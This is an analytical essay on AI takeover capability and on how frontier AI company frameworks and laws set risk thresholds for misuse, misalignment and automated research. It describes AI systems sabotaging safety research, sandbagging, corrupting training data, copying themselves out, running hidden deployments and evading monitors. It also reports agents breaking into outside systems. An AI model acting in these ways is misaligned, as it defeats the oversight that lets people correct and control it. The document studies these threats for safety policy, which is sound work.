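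This case is the small group with the obedient army from the earlier table. Because the attacker is human, one can calculate uplift even though people would lose control rather than their lives. If a serving president has a 2% chance of ending elections for good without AI and a 20% chance with it, the uplift is 18 percentage points.

People using an AI to take over would probably need a much weaker system than one that could take over by itself, because they already have access to some of what they need. The president commands an army, and the head of an AI company has the computers. A system with a W of 1 in 10,000 on its own might be enough to give the president that 20%.

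An AI system that carries out every order from its owner will not rebel and take over, but it will help the owner stage a coup if told to. A system that refuses unlawful orders is a better protection against a coup, provided that the plotter can't train the refusals away.

Secret loyalties make the two kinds of takeover harder to tell apart. Carlsmith counts an AI system as having "gone rogue" only if neither its user nor its designer intended it to seek power, so he treats a system deliberately built to seek power as an edge case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) puts deliberately engineered misalignment under a separate heading and rates the risk from it as low.

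### Four hypothetical systems

The first hypothetical system could design a pathogen worse than any in nature, but it runs on an isolated computer and can only exchange text with its operators. Its W depends almost entirely on whether it could talk an operator into building something. Even then, releasing a pathogen would cause destruction without giving the system power, and it would still depend on people to keep its computers running. The same system could be far past M, because a terrorist group with a laboratory would need only a copy of the design.

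A million copies of an AI system with the skill of an ordinary expert could work 168 hours a week instead of 40. Even at human speed, they would do the work of about four million full-time staff, more than any company employs. But they could not do physical work themselves, and a method that stops one copy might stop them all. Whether they could win depends mostly on the defences. They might accumulate money, servers and employees on several continents if nobody noticed for a year, but their chance of winning would be close to zero if the owners of the data centres noticed within the hour and cut the power.

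An AI system with modest capabilities could kill many people if it commanded a state's weapons, but it would have trouble keeping any power it gained. Missiles need crews, fuel and spare parts, and a system that couldn't run an economy or organise repairs would depend on the people it had just threatened. It might rule by blackmail for a while, but a clever government would stall. Most of the danger comes from the decision to give the system command, so a threshold based only on the system's skills would miss it. The obvious precaution is a rule about which people or systems may control the weapons.

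Willing human allies can do tasks that the other systems cannot do without hands, such as renting buildings, opening bank accounts, signing contracts and working in a laboratory. Some might know what they were doing and expect a reward, while others might think they worked for an ordinary firm. Such allies would remove most of what kept the weapons designer in the first case harmless. It can be hard to tell whether the AI system or its allies took over. A reasonable test is which side could remove the other afterwards. If the allies could still switch the system off and stay in power, they have carried out a coup with AI help.

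### Is capability the same as power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this whole line of thought in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think people who fear a takeover too readily assume that a capable system would be a powerful one. Power is the ability to change the world, and an AI system's power depends on what people connect it to and let it decide, as well as on its skill. People have usually been slow to trust a new technology with important work. They test it on small jobs first, so a system that pursued its goals recklessly would show this on errands long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather control how people use AI and make society more resilient than limit what models can do.

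Their distinction is correct, and the definition of W already contains it, since access and defences are among its conditions. But it undermines the idea that a model has a fixed T that a skills test could measure. This is a problem for anyone who wants a takeover threshold, because a developer can test skill but can only guess how much access its customers will grant in two years' time.

It is less clear that slow adoption will keep people safe. It is good protection against a clumsy system that can't hide its faults, but poor protection against one that behaves well on minor tasks because it understands that they come before important ones. AI systems can also gain access that nobody gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used their skill to break into Hugging Face's systems. This was far from a takeover, but the agents' capability got them access at a company with a strong interest in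 preventing it.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND Corporation researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined what it would take for AI to kill everyone, which is harder than defeating humanity. They considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate with powerful greenhouse gases. They thought extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely spread, but they could not rule it out. An AI system would need to aim for extinction, control key physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping while avoiding detection, and be able to keep going after the people who maintained it were gone.

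RAND's argument is often a good answer to stories in which a clever program decides to end the world. It applies less to takeover, which doesn't need two of the four requirements. A system could take power without aiming at extinction, and it wouldn't have to survive without human maintainers if it could make them keep working, as dictators do. It would still need control over physical systems and the ability to get human help, and both depend on what people grant it as well as on what it can do. RAND's work therefore gives a reason to expect extinction to be much harder than takeover, but it doesn't show that takeover is out of reach.

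Narayanan and Kapoor probably have the stronger argument about present systems, since AI does not yet run armies or power grids. But their reassurance depends on AI's access staying narrow, and companies are working hard to widen it.

### What researchers assess instead

Nobody can test takeover capability directly. A realistic test would need real defences, including governments, banks and armies that didn't know it was a test, and if the AI system succeeded, it would really have taken over. A simulation is safe because it leaves out the rest of the world, which is also why it proves little. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty as one of timing, because a loss of control may be irreversible by the time anyone can observe it.

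Researchers therefore study narrower abilities that a takeover would probably require. METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment examined rogue deployments, in which agents run inside a company without its knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents at the time could not hide a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

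This is useful evidence about W, because a system that can't hold out against one determined company is very unlikely to hold out against all of humanity, at least if it starts inside that company. The conclusion applies only to the agents of early 2026, and it doesn't cover a system that people have already given an army.

In a November 2026 paper, Huang's team tried to build a single measure of loss of control from three factors: a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They scored 13 models on 29 tasks covering 13 narrower traits, such as self-preservation, skill at cyberattacks and deception. They multiply the three factors to get the loss-of-control score, so a model that scores zero on any factor scores zero overall.

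To test whether the score predicted how models behaved, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios with 20 variations each, for a total of 400 cases. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful objective in a contained simulation and a monitoring model did not catch it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84. That is high, but with only 13 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. When the researchers compared models scenario by scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

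Some of the agreement comes from the design, because each scenario combined one trait from each factor. Models that scored badly on those traits then failed at tasks that required them. The agreement suggests that testing the traits separately can stand in for more resource-intensive simulations, but it doesn't show that either would predict a real loss of control.

A takeover threshold depends on what a model could do if it tried, and multiplying the scores hides this too. A model with 0.8 for capability, 0.8 for evasion and 0.1 for motive scores 0.064, and so does a model with 0.4 for all three, but the first could do far more damage if it tried. Huang's team measure something closer to the whole risk than to W, but their results support keeping the parts separate. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often.

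### Anthropic's August 2026 assessment and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, contains the most detailed public assessment of misalignment risk at a single company. Its section on "misalignment in high-stakes settings" covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable internal model, as they stood on 15 July. (Anthropic's framework also has a threshold for such systems.) The company raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes to recent cybersecurity incidents.

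Anthropic did not try to estimate the chance of a takeover. It looked at eight routes by which a model might do serious damage:

- holding back effort on safety research in general
- undermining particular pieces of safety research
- leaving hidden weaknesses in code for later misaligned models to use
- corrupting the data used to train later models
- copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
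- running undetected inside the company
- undermining research at other well-resourced AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

Most of these are sabotage, as the 2025 pilot uses the term, and none is itself a takeover. The harm would come later, perhaps through a different model.

To estimate the risk, Anthropic distinguished misalignment that it already knows about from unknown misalignment. It then divided the unknown kind into pervasive misalignment, which would show itself across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each of the three kinds,

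risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

The first factor covers motive, the second covers ability and access, and the third covers defences. Anthropic based much of its case on the first. It judged that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely", partly because earlier models with similar training had not shown it. It judged that the expected harm from the other two kinds was low and that people would probably prevent catastrophic harm from them. It was less confident about preventing such harm from pervasive misalignment that had escaped notice, which it called only "somewhat likely". Many of its claims also depend on its opening claim that the models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving without leaving evidence.

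By thezvi's account, these claims alone pointed to a very low risk, and Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. He agrees with the rating but not with much of the reasoning. He argues that if pervasive misalignment exists, it has gone undetected, and people are unlikely to prevent harm from something they haven't noticed. He doubts the company could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out of its systems. He also doubts eight routes are enough, because a model might find one that nobody had listed. And Anthropic took some time to notice that an evaluation had given its models unintended internet access 141,006 times, with three intrusions into real websites. It found out in a review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

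thezvi also makes a point about the arithmetic. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk had to be at least "low" whatever the other claims showed.

METR published an outside review of part of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. This agreement adds only a little evidence, because the reviewers worked from Anthropic's own account. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing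 and that they changed none of their conclusions.

A rating of "low" is compatible with very different values of W. A company could give that rating to a weak model whose motives it distrusted or to a powerful model whose motives it trusted. Anthropic argues in places that its current models could not carry out all the steps that a catastrophe would require. That argument will weaken as models improve, and the case for a low rating will have to rest more on what Anthropic believes about the models' motives.

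## Which dangers published frameworks and laws set thresholds for

Most published thresholds concern people misusing an AI system rather than the system acting by itself. In the frameworks of seven large developers, 14 areas of danger involve a human attacker, four involve an AI system acting for itself, and five involve faster AI research. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind thresholds closest to takeover are still well short of it. The balance is different in laws, and California's frontier AI law explicitly covers a model that evades human control.

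### Counting the areas of danger

Companies divide the same danger differently. Microsoft grades a model's help with weapons on four levels, from low to critical, while Anthropic has two separate thresholds for weapons. Counting every level would give Microsoft extra weight for a concern it shares with the other companies, so the table counts areas of danger instead. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

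| Developer | A human attacker | An AI system acting for itself | Faster AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Automated research |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | None | AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Misalignment | Machine-learning research |
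| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | Loss of control | None |
| xAI | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks | Loss of control | None |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks | None | Advanced autonomy, including AI research |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks | None | Automated AI research |
| **Total** | **14** | **4** | **5** |

Anthropic's entries come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Meta's come from version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The rest follow METR's December 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. After that survey, Google DeepMind merged its areas for misalignment and machine-learning research in April 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework. Much of OpenAI's text dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses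 Frontier RL Training*.

Some entries could be counted differently. Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" might describe an AI system acting for itself as easily as one doing research, which would make those totals five and four. A model might manipulate people for its own ends, and xAI groups weapons and cyberattacks together as "malicious use". In the other direction, one could count Anthropic's two weapons thresholds separately and Google's merged areas as one. Depending on these choices, misuse accounts for 55% to 65% of the total.

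The classification of cyberattacks affects the count more, because AI agents can now carry out whole attacks. Moving all six cyber entries to the middle column would reduce misuse to 8 of 23 and raise AI acting for itself to 10. Most of them should stay under misuse, because a criminal who orders an agent to break into a bank is still misusing it. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify because nobody ordered it. A cyber threshold can identify the skill that made such an attack possible, but both a criminal and a misaligned model could use that skill.

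All twelve companies that METR surveyed covered some kind of misuse, and six covered automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver and xAI covered AI systems acting for themselves, though Anthropic and Meta have since done so too.

### How companies word their misuse thresholds

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to the formula for misuse uplift. In version 3.0 of its framework, a model reaches the threshold for CBRN weapons when it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. This threshold accounts for the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage, but Google decides what counts as severe.

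OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices, defined as people with a basic technical background, meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the Critical level if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Microsoft also treats expert help with a highly dangerous new weapon as critical, but it gives the same rating to a model that gives someone with little skill a lot of help with a known weapon. A chatbot that could coach a complete beginner through a known attack might therefore be critical at Microsoft but only High at OpenAI.

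Anthropic is the only one of the seven companies without a separate threshold for cyberattacks. Its models have broken into real organisations during tests, so the threshold isn't missing because they lack the ability. A company can still assess a danger without a formal threshold for it, but it has promised less about what it will do.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic pairs each threshold with two sets of precautions, one it plans to take itself and one it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to take the second set if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

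Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns misuse by humans. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with limited expertise, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic responds with filters, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. It thinks a developer should be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

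The novel-weapons threshold, which Anthropic reworded in May 2026, also covers misuse, but its precautions must work against well-funded teams with expert staff. Anthropic says this would probably require security at roughly the RAND Corporation's level SL4, which is meant to stop most routine operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations.

The automated-research threshold concerns AI that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic has determined, based on the models it expects, that it meets this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

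This threshold measures how much AI research has sped up, but its recommended precautions cover nearly every kind of attacker. A developer should be able to argue that state-backed users, malicious employees and the AI systems themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and its controls on employees should apply even to the chief executive. Of Anthropic's thresholds, this one comes closest to addressing a small group that uses obedient AI to seize power, but faster AI research would trigger the controls, rather than a measurement of how much a model would help a coup.

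Anthropic's promises to delay development also depend on the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has a model past that threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Simply counting thresholds therefore understates how much the research threshold matters in this framework.

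### The threshold nearest to takeover

The remaining threshold, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and by stealth. A system reaches the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".

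Anthropic expects this to apply first to models used inside AI companies, where the models might tamper with their successors' training or with evidence about their safety. It might later apply to systems in governments.

Much of Anthropic's threshold resembles the definition of takeover capability. It is based on what an AI system could do "if directed toward this goal", whether deliberately or by accident, which serves the same purpose as "if it tried" in that definition. The threshold also depends on access, so a model could cross it on the day a company put it in charge of checking code.

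But a system can raise the odds of a catastrophe without being able to cause one itself, like the model that secretly corrupted a safety experiment in the earlier example. If the sabotage raised the successor's chance of taking over from 1% to 4%, that catastrophe would be four times as likely, but the first model's own W would stay close to zero.

Anthropic also uses "irreversible" in a way that fits sabotage better than takeover. It explains that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, since people can usually repair a fault once they find it. A takeover might be irreversible even if everyone noticed it. Evidence that a model can't hide its actions is therefore good evidence against irreversible sabotage, but weaker evidence against a takeover by a system that no longer needs to hide.

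The later catastrophe doesn't have to be a takeover either. A model could weaken its successor's filters, and a terrorist group could then use the successor to start a pandemic. The sabotage would have made a global catastrophe more likely, even though humans remained in control.

A system could become capable of takeover without first crossing this threshold, because the threshold requires people to rely on the system. A model with extraordinary hacking skills, kept on an isolated computer and trusted with nothing, would not meet that condition even if it could escape and take over. Such a model would probably cross the automated-research threshold, but only because a model that good at hacking would probably also be good at AI research.

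The threshold is still useful as an early warning. Anthropic says that as the risk becomes harder to rule out, a developer's argument that its models are safe will probably need some combination of restrictions on the models, monitoring, and evidence about their abilities and inclinations. But the threshold does not measure how close a model is to T, because a model that can barely corrupt an experiment and a model that could overpower every government would both be past it.

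### Reasoning, self-improvement and honesty

Google DeepMind based its loss-of-control thresholds on "instrumental reasoning", its term for working out what steps would serve a goal, such as behaving well during tests to avoid retraining. In versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, a model reached the lower level when it was good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reached the higher level when Google could not rule this out even with automated monitoring of the model's reasoning.

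These levels concern whether the people who operate a model can control it. Google DeepMind (2025) described the danger as interference with operators' ability to direct, change or shut down a model. A model could resist control in one data centre for a week, until an engineer noticed its electricity use and stopped it, and still be far from gaining lasting power over humanity.

Google's levels also differ from Anthropic's threshold in that they depend mainly on a model's skill at planning and concealment, whereas an old model can cross Anthropic's threshold if a company gives it more access. Access and skill are both part of W, and a takeover threshold would need to include them together.

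Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) put misalignment and machine-learning research into a single area. Grouping them makes sense because a model that does much of a company's AI research has many chances to sabotage it. But a company might then look for misalignment only in models that are good at research, and miss a misaligned model that is mediocre at research but excellent at deception. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the update an improvement overall but criticised its continued reliance on the company's own judgement.

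OpenAI's self-improvement category measures research output. In version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, a model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a major new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace sustained for several months.

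A system could meet that description while obeying every instruction and having no way to act outside OpenAI's computers. It could also help the company build a successor that could take over. The category therefore measures how fast OpenAI might approach T but doesn't specify where T is. The same framework lists self-replication and undermining safeguards as subjects for research but sets no capability thresholds for them.

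xAI's loss-of-control threshold is further still from takeover capability. In its August 2025 framework, the company would accept a model for release if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe. This measures a tendency to lie. A feeble chatbot could fail the test, and a system able to defeat humanity could pass it.

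Meta added a section on loss of control in its 2026 framework. It applied the framework to its Muse Spark model in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* and judged the remaining risk acceptable in all three areas.

### How the mix changed from 2023 to 2026

Early frameworks also covered AI systems acting on their own. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, which is roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. OpenAI's first draft, from December 2023, covered "model autonomy", which included surviving and spreading outside the company's control. Google's first version, from May 2024, had levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*.

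Companies then moved away from self-replication. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it no longer thought the abilities described there were dangerous enough on their own to require stronger safeguards. The same update added a threshold for AI research. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced autonomy with self-improvement and stopped tracking persuasion. The second version of Google's framework, from February 2025, covered misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims.

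Anthropic's old policy handled misalignment through its research threshold. If a model crossed it, the company had to identify the main dangers from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. By February 2026 it was hard to rule out that models had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic (2026) published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, even though it judged that this model had not crossed it. The rewritten policy that took effect later that month gave misaligned systems their own threshold, whereas Google's merger two months later did the opposite.

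The frameworks again cover the danger of AI systems acting for themselves. Companies used to ask whether a model could survive outside the laboratory. Anthropic and Google now pay more attention to what a model could do from inside it, which makes sense when models write much of a developer's code.

### What the laws cover

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

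- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The California law therefore covers escape only when the escape contributes to enough harm. A model that copied itself to a rented server and did nothing more would not meet the definition unless it created a material risk of such harm. A takeover would almost certainly exceed the threshold for damage, even if it did not exceed the one for deaths. A president who used obedient AI to end elections might fall outside the definition, because the systems would be under human supervision and would not have evaded anyone's control.

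The law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and it lets them choose the thresholds. Because that risk includes evading control, a framework that covered only weapons would be hard to defend. But a company could comply by setting a threshold for deception or sabotage without ever trying to locate T. Anthropic keeps its compliance documents separate from its scaling policy, which uses "catastrophic" for harms far greater than 50 deaths, such as existential threats.

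New York's RAISE Act started from a narrower definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill did not cover a model's escape without such harm. Later amendments closely aligned the Act with California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

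The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The code names four risks that every signatory with a model in the highest category must assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes.

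| Text | Harm required | An AI system that escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Covered if it could contribute to that much harm |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Covered only if it acts alone in a way that would be a serious crime |
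| RAISE Act, as amended | Close to SB 53 | Covered on much the same terms as in SB 53 |
| EU Code of Practice | No fixed number in the definition of loss of control | Covered directly |

The European definition is the broadest because losing control of one model is enough to meet it. The code also goes further on thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes its requirement that signatories define measurable tiers based on model capabilities for each of the four risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A signatory therefore needs such a tier for loss of control, but could set it at the ability to evade a monitor, at takeover, or anywhere in between.

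### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for American legislation. They would apply only to frontier developers, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, which gives the details:

- **Risk assessments:** companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
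- **Tests and audits:** government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
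- **Pacing:** regulators could block training or release when a model passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

Federal law would set a minimum, and states could require more. Companies would remain liable for damage caused by their carelessness even if they had followed the rules, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own models.

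The proposal would require testing for loss of control, which only some companies' frameworks include voluntarily. The waiting period would address faster research by giving people time to study a new model before it helped build the next one. It would work even if nobody knew where T was, although 90 days might be too short to find a model's hidden aims.

Pacing depends much more on where the thresholds are. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power and wants a qualified agency to set them, but he doesn't say where they should be. The agency would have to decide how much a model may help an attacker, how much power it may have itself, and what safety improvements would justify going further.

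## Why most published thresholds concern misuse

Of the 23 areas of danger in the seven large developers' frameworks, 14 concern human attackers. Companies rarely explain directly why most areas concern attackers, so several of the usual explanations are inferred from the companies' behavior.

| Explanation | Who gives it |
|---|---|
| Misuse becomes possible at lower capability | Partly the companies: Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they concentrated on nearer dangers, but that this favours misuse is an inference |
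| Tests can compare people with and without the model | OpenAI, which sets thresholds only for dangers it can measure |
| Developers already have safeguards against misuse | Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in part |
| Nobody has to settle what AI systems want | No company; this is an inference |
| Misuse fits existing law on weapons and crime | Mostly an inference |
| Companies prefer thresholds they can cross without stopping | Critics; an Anthropic adviser confirms the pressure but not the motive |

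### The nearer danger

If a model can help a terrorist long before it can overpower a government, a company with limited time will write the misuse threshold first. This assumes that companies write thresholds in the order they expect to need them.

There is some evidence for the second assumption. Anthropic used to group its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models improved. In 2023 it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues made a similar choice in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They gave priority to dangers for which they could foresee how the necessary abilities would arise, and left new risks from superintelligence for later work. They thought a developer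 could still argue that a misaligned model of the time could not do severe harm even if it tried, but warned that this argument "may stop applying soon".

The order of events fits this explanation poorly. If companies had written thresholds for the nearest dangers first, they would have started with misuse and added AI systems acting on their own as models improved. But Anthropic and OpenAI both covered autonomy in 2023, when models were little more than chat interfaces, and then replaced or downgraded those thresholds in 2024 and 2025 as AI agents got better. Nearness explains why some thresholds are detailed and others vague, but it doesn't explain as well why some dangers have thresholds and others don't.

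### People as a yardstick

Researchers can test for misuse by giving the same task to people with and without the model and comparing the results. They have no such comparison for takeover, which nobody can safely test directly.

OpenAI makes measurability a formal requirement. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a danger gets capability thresholds only if it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the AI system to severe harm.
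- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI could build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** the harm could not have happened in that form with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly repair it.

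A takeover would be severe, new and irremediable. People disagree about whether it is plausible, and it would most clearly fail the requirement that a risk be measurable. OpenAI put self-replication and resistance to shutdown among its "research categories", which cover abilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, or that don't cause direct harm.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, has the same split. METR suggests testing for help with weapons through an uplift trial with technically trained non-experts. For automated AI research, it suggests testing the model on research tasks but also asks for a written argument that the model will not cause outcomes such as sabotaged safety research.

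This advantage has limits. By the time Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that developers have more powerful models by the end.

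Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi puts the gap between model releases at about two months, so four new models could have come out in that time. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, called this uncertainty about risk the "grey zone" in a post on the day of the announcement. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that would come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade governments to act.

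A model that fails an easy misuse test probably can't help much with the hard task, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. This was an advantage while models kept failing, though takeover tests share it, as METR's assessment of rogue deployments showed. Measurability is a good explanation of why companies chose misuse thresholds a few years ago, but it is a weaker reason to prefer them now that models pass the easy tests.

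### Safeguards that already exist

A capability threshold is a promise to do something, so it is easier to write one when there is something to do. Shah and colleagues come closest to a developer's justification for treating misuse and misalignment separately. They divide dangers by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the precautions depend on it:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes.
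- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI system causes harm without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** many people, organisations or AI systems interact badly, and no single one of them is at fault.

They set aside mistakes, most of which ordinary safety engineering should deal with, and structural risks, which often need new norms or institutions that one developer can't supply.

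The plan against misuse is to keep attackers from getting access to dangerous abilities. The safeguards that do this are expensive and can get in the way of legitimate users, so the developer first tests whether the model has the dangerous ability and adds the safeguards only if it reaches the threshold.

The first line of defence against misalignment is to train the model to pursue the intended goals, using AI to help people judge work they could not check alone. The second is to treat the model like an employee nobody fully trusts, with limited access and constant monitoring. A developer has reason to train a model well at any level of capability, so it has less need for a threshold to trigger that training. The second line of defence costs money, however, and a developer could use a takeover threshold to decide when to pay for it.

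Shah's team acknowledge that misuse and misalignment can overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself, and the team would then use the precautions for both dangers.

Anthropic's record supports the link between thresholds and available safeguards. Karnofsky says the company's policy led it to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build filters into the products, other staff handled complaints and requests for exemptions, and partners selling the models had to run the same filters. He doubts this would have happened without something like the policy. He concludes that a safety goal motivates a company best when it is ambitious but achievable.

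But choosing dangers by the available remedies can favour those that are easier to address over those that matter more. Karnofsky himself says that novices making such weapons is not in the "maximal-stakes category", and he is unsure whether stopping them deserved so much of the company's energy. The remedies also don't cover all misuse. Anthropic points out that RAND considers its highest security level, meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable hacking organisations, "currently not possible".

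Developers have begun to build safeguards against AI systems that act for themselves. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has required continuous monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff receive a serious alert and can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. The argument that a takeover threshold would have no precautions to trigger is therefore harder to make than it was in 2023.

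### What AI systems want

Almost everyone accepts that some people want to do mass harm, but people disagree bitterly about whether an AI system would ever try to seize power. A company that published a takeover threshold might therefore seem to have taken a side, whereas even a regulator who thinks rogue AI is science fiction can support a threshold for weapons. None of the companies gives this as a reason for focusing on misuse. But Anthropic hoped that its thresholds would build consensus about the risks, and the most contested risk would have been an odd place to start.

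One objection is that a takeover threshold doesn't depend on the disputed premise about what AI systems want, because it concerns what a system could do if it tried. A bank limits how much a cashier can pay out without believing that its cashiers are thieves. OpenAI wrote a definition of this kind for self-replication, which covers a model that copies itself "when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". The dispute becomes unavoidable only once a model has crossed the threshold and somebody has to decide how much to spend on precautions.

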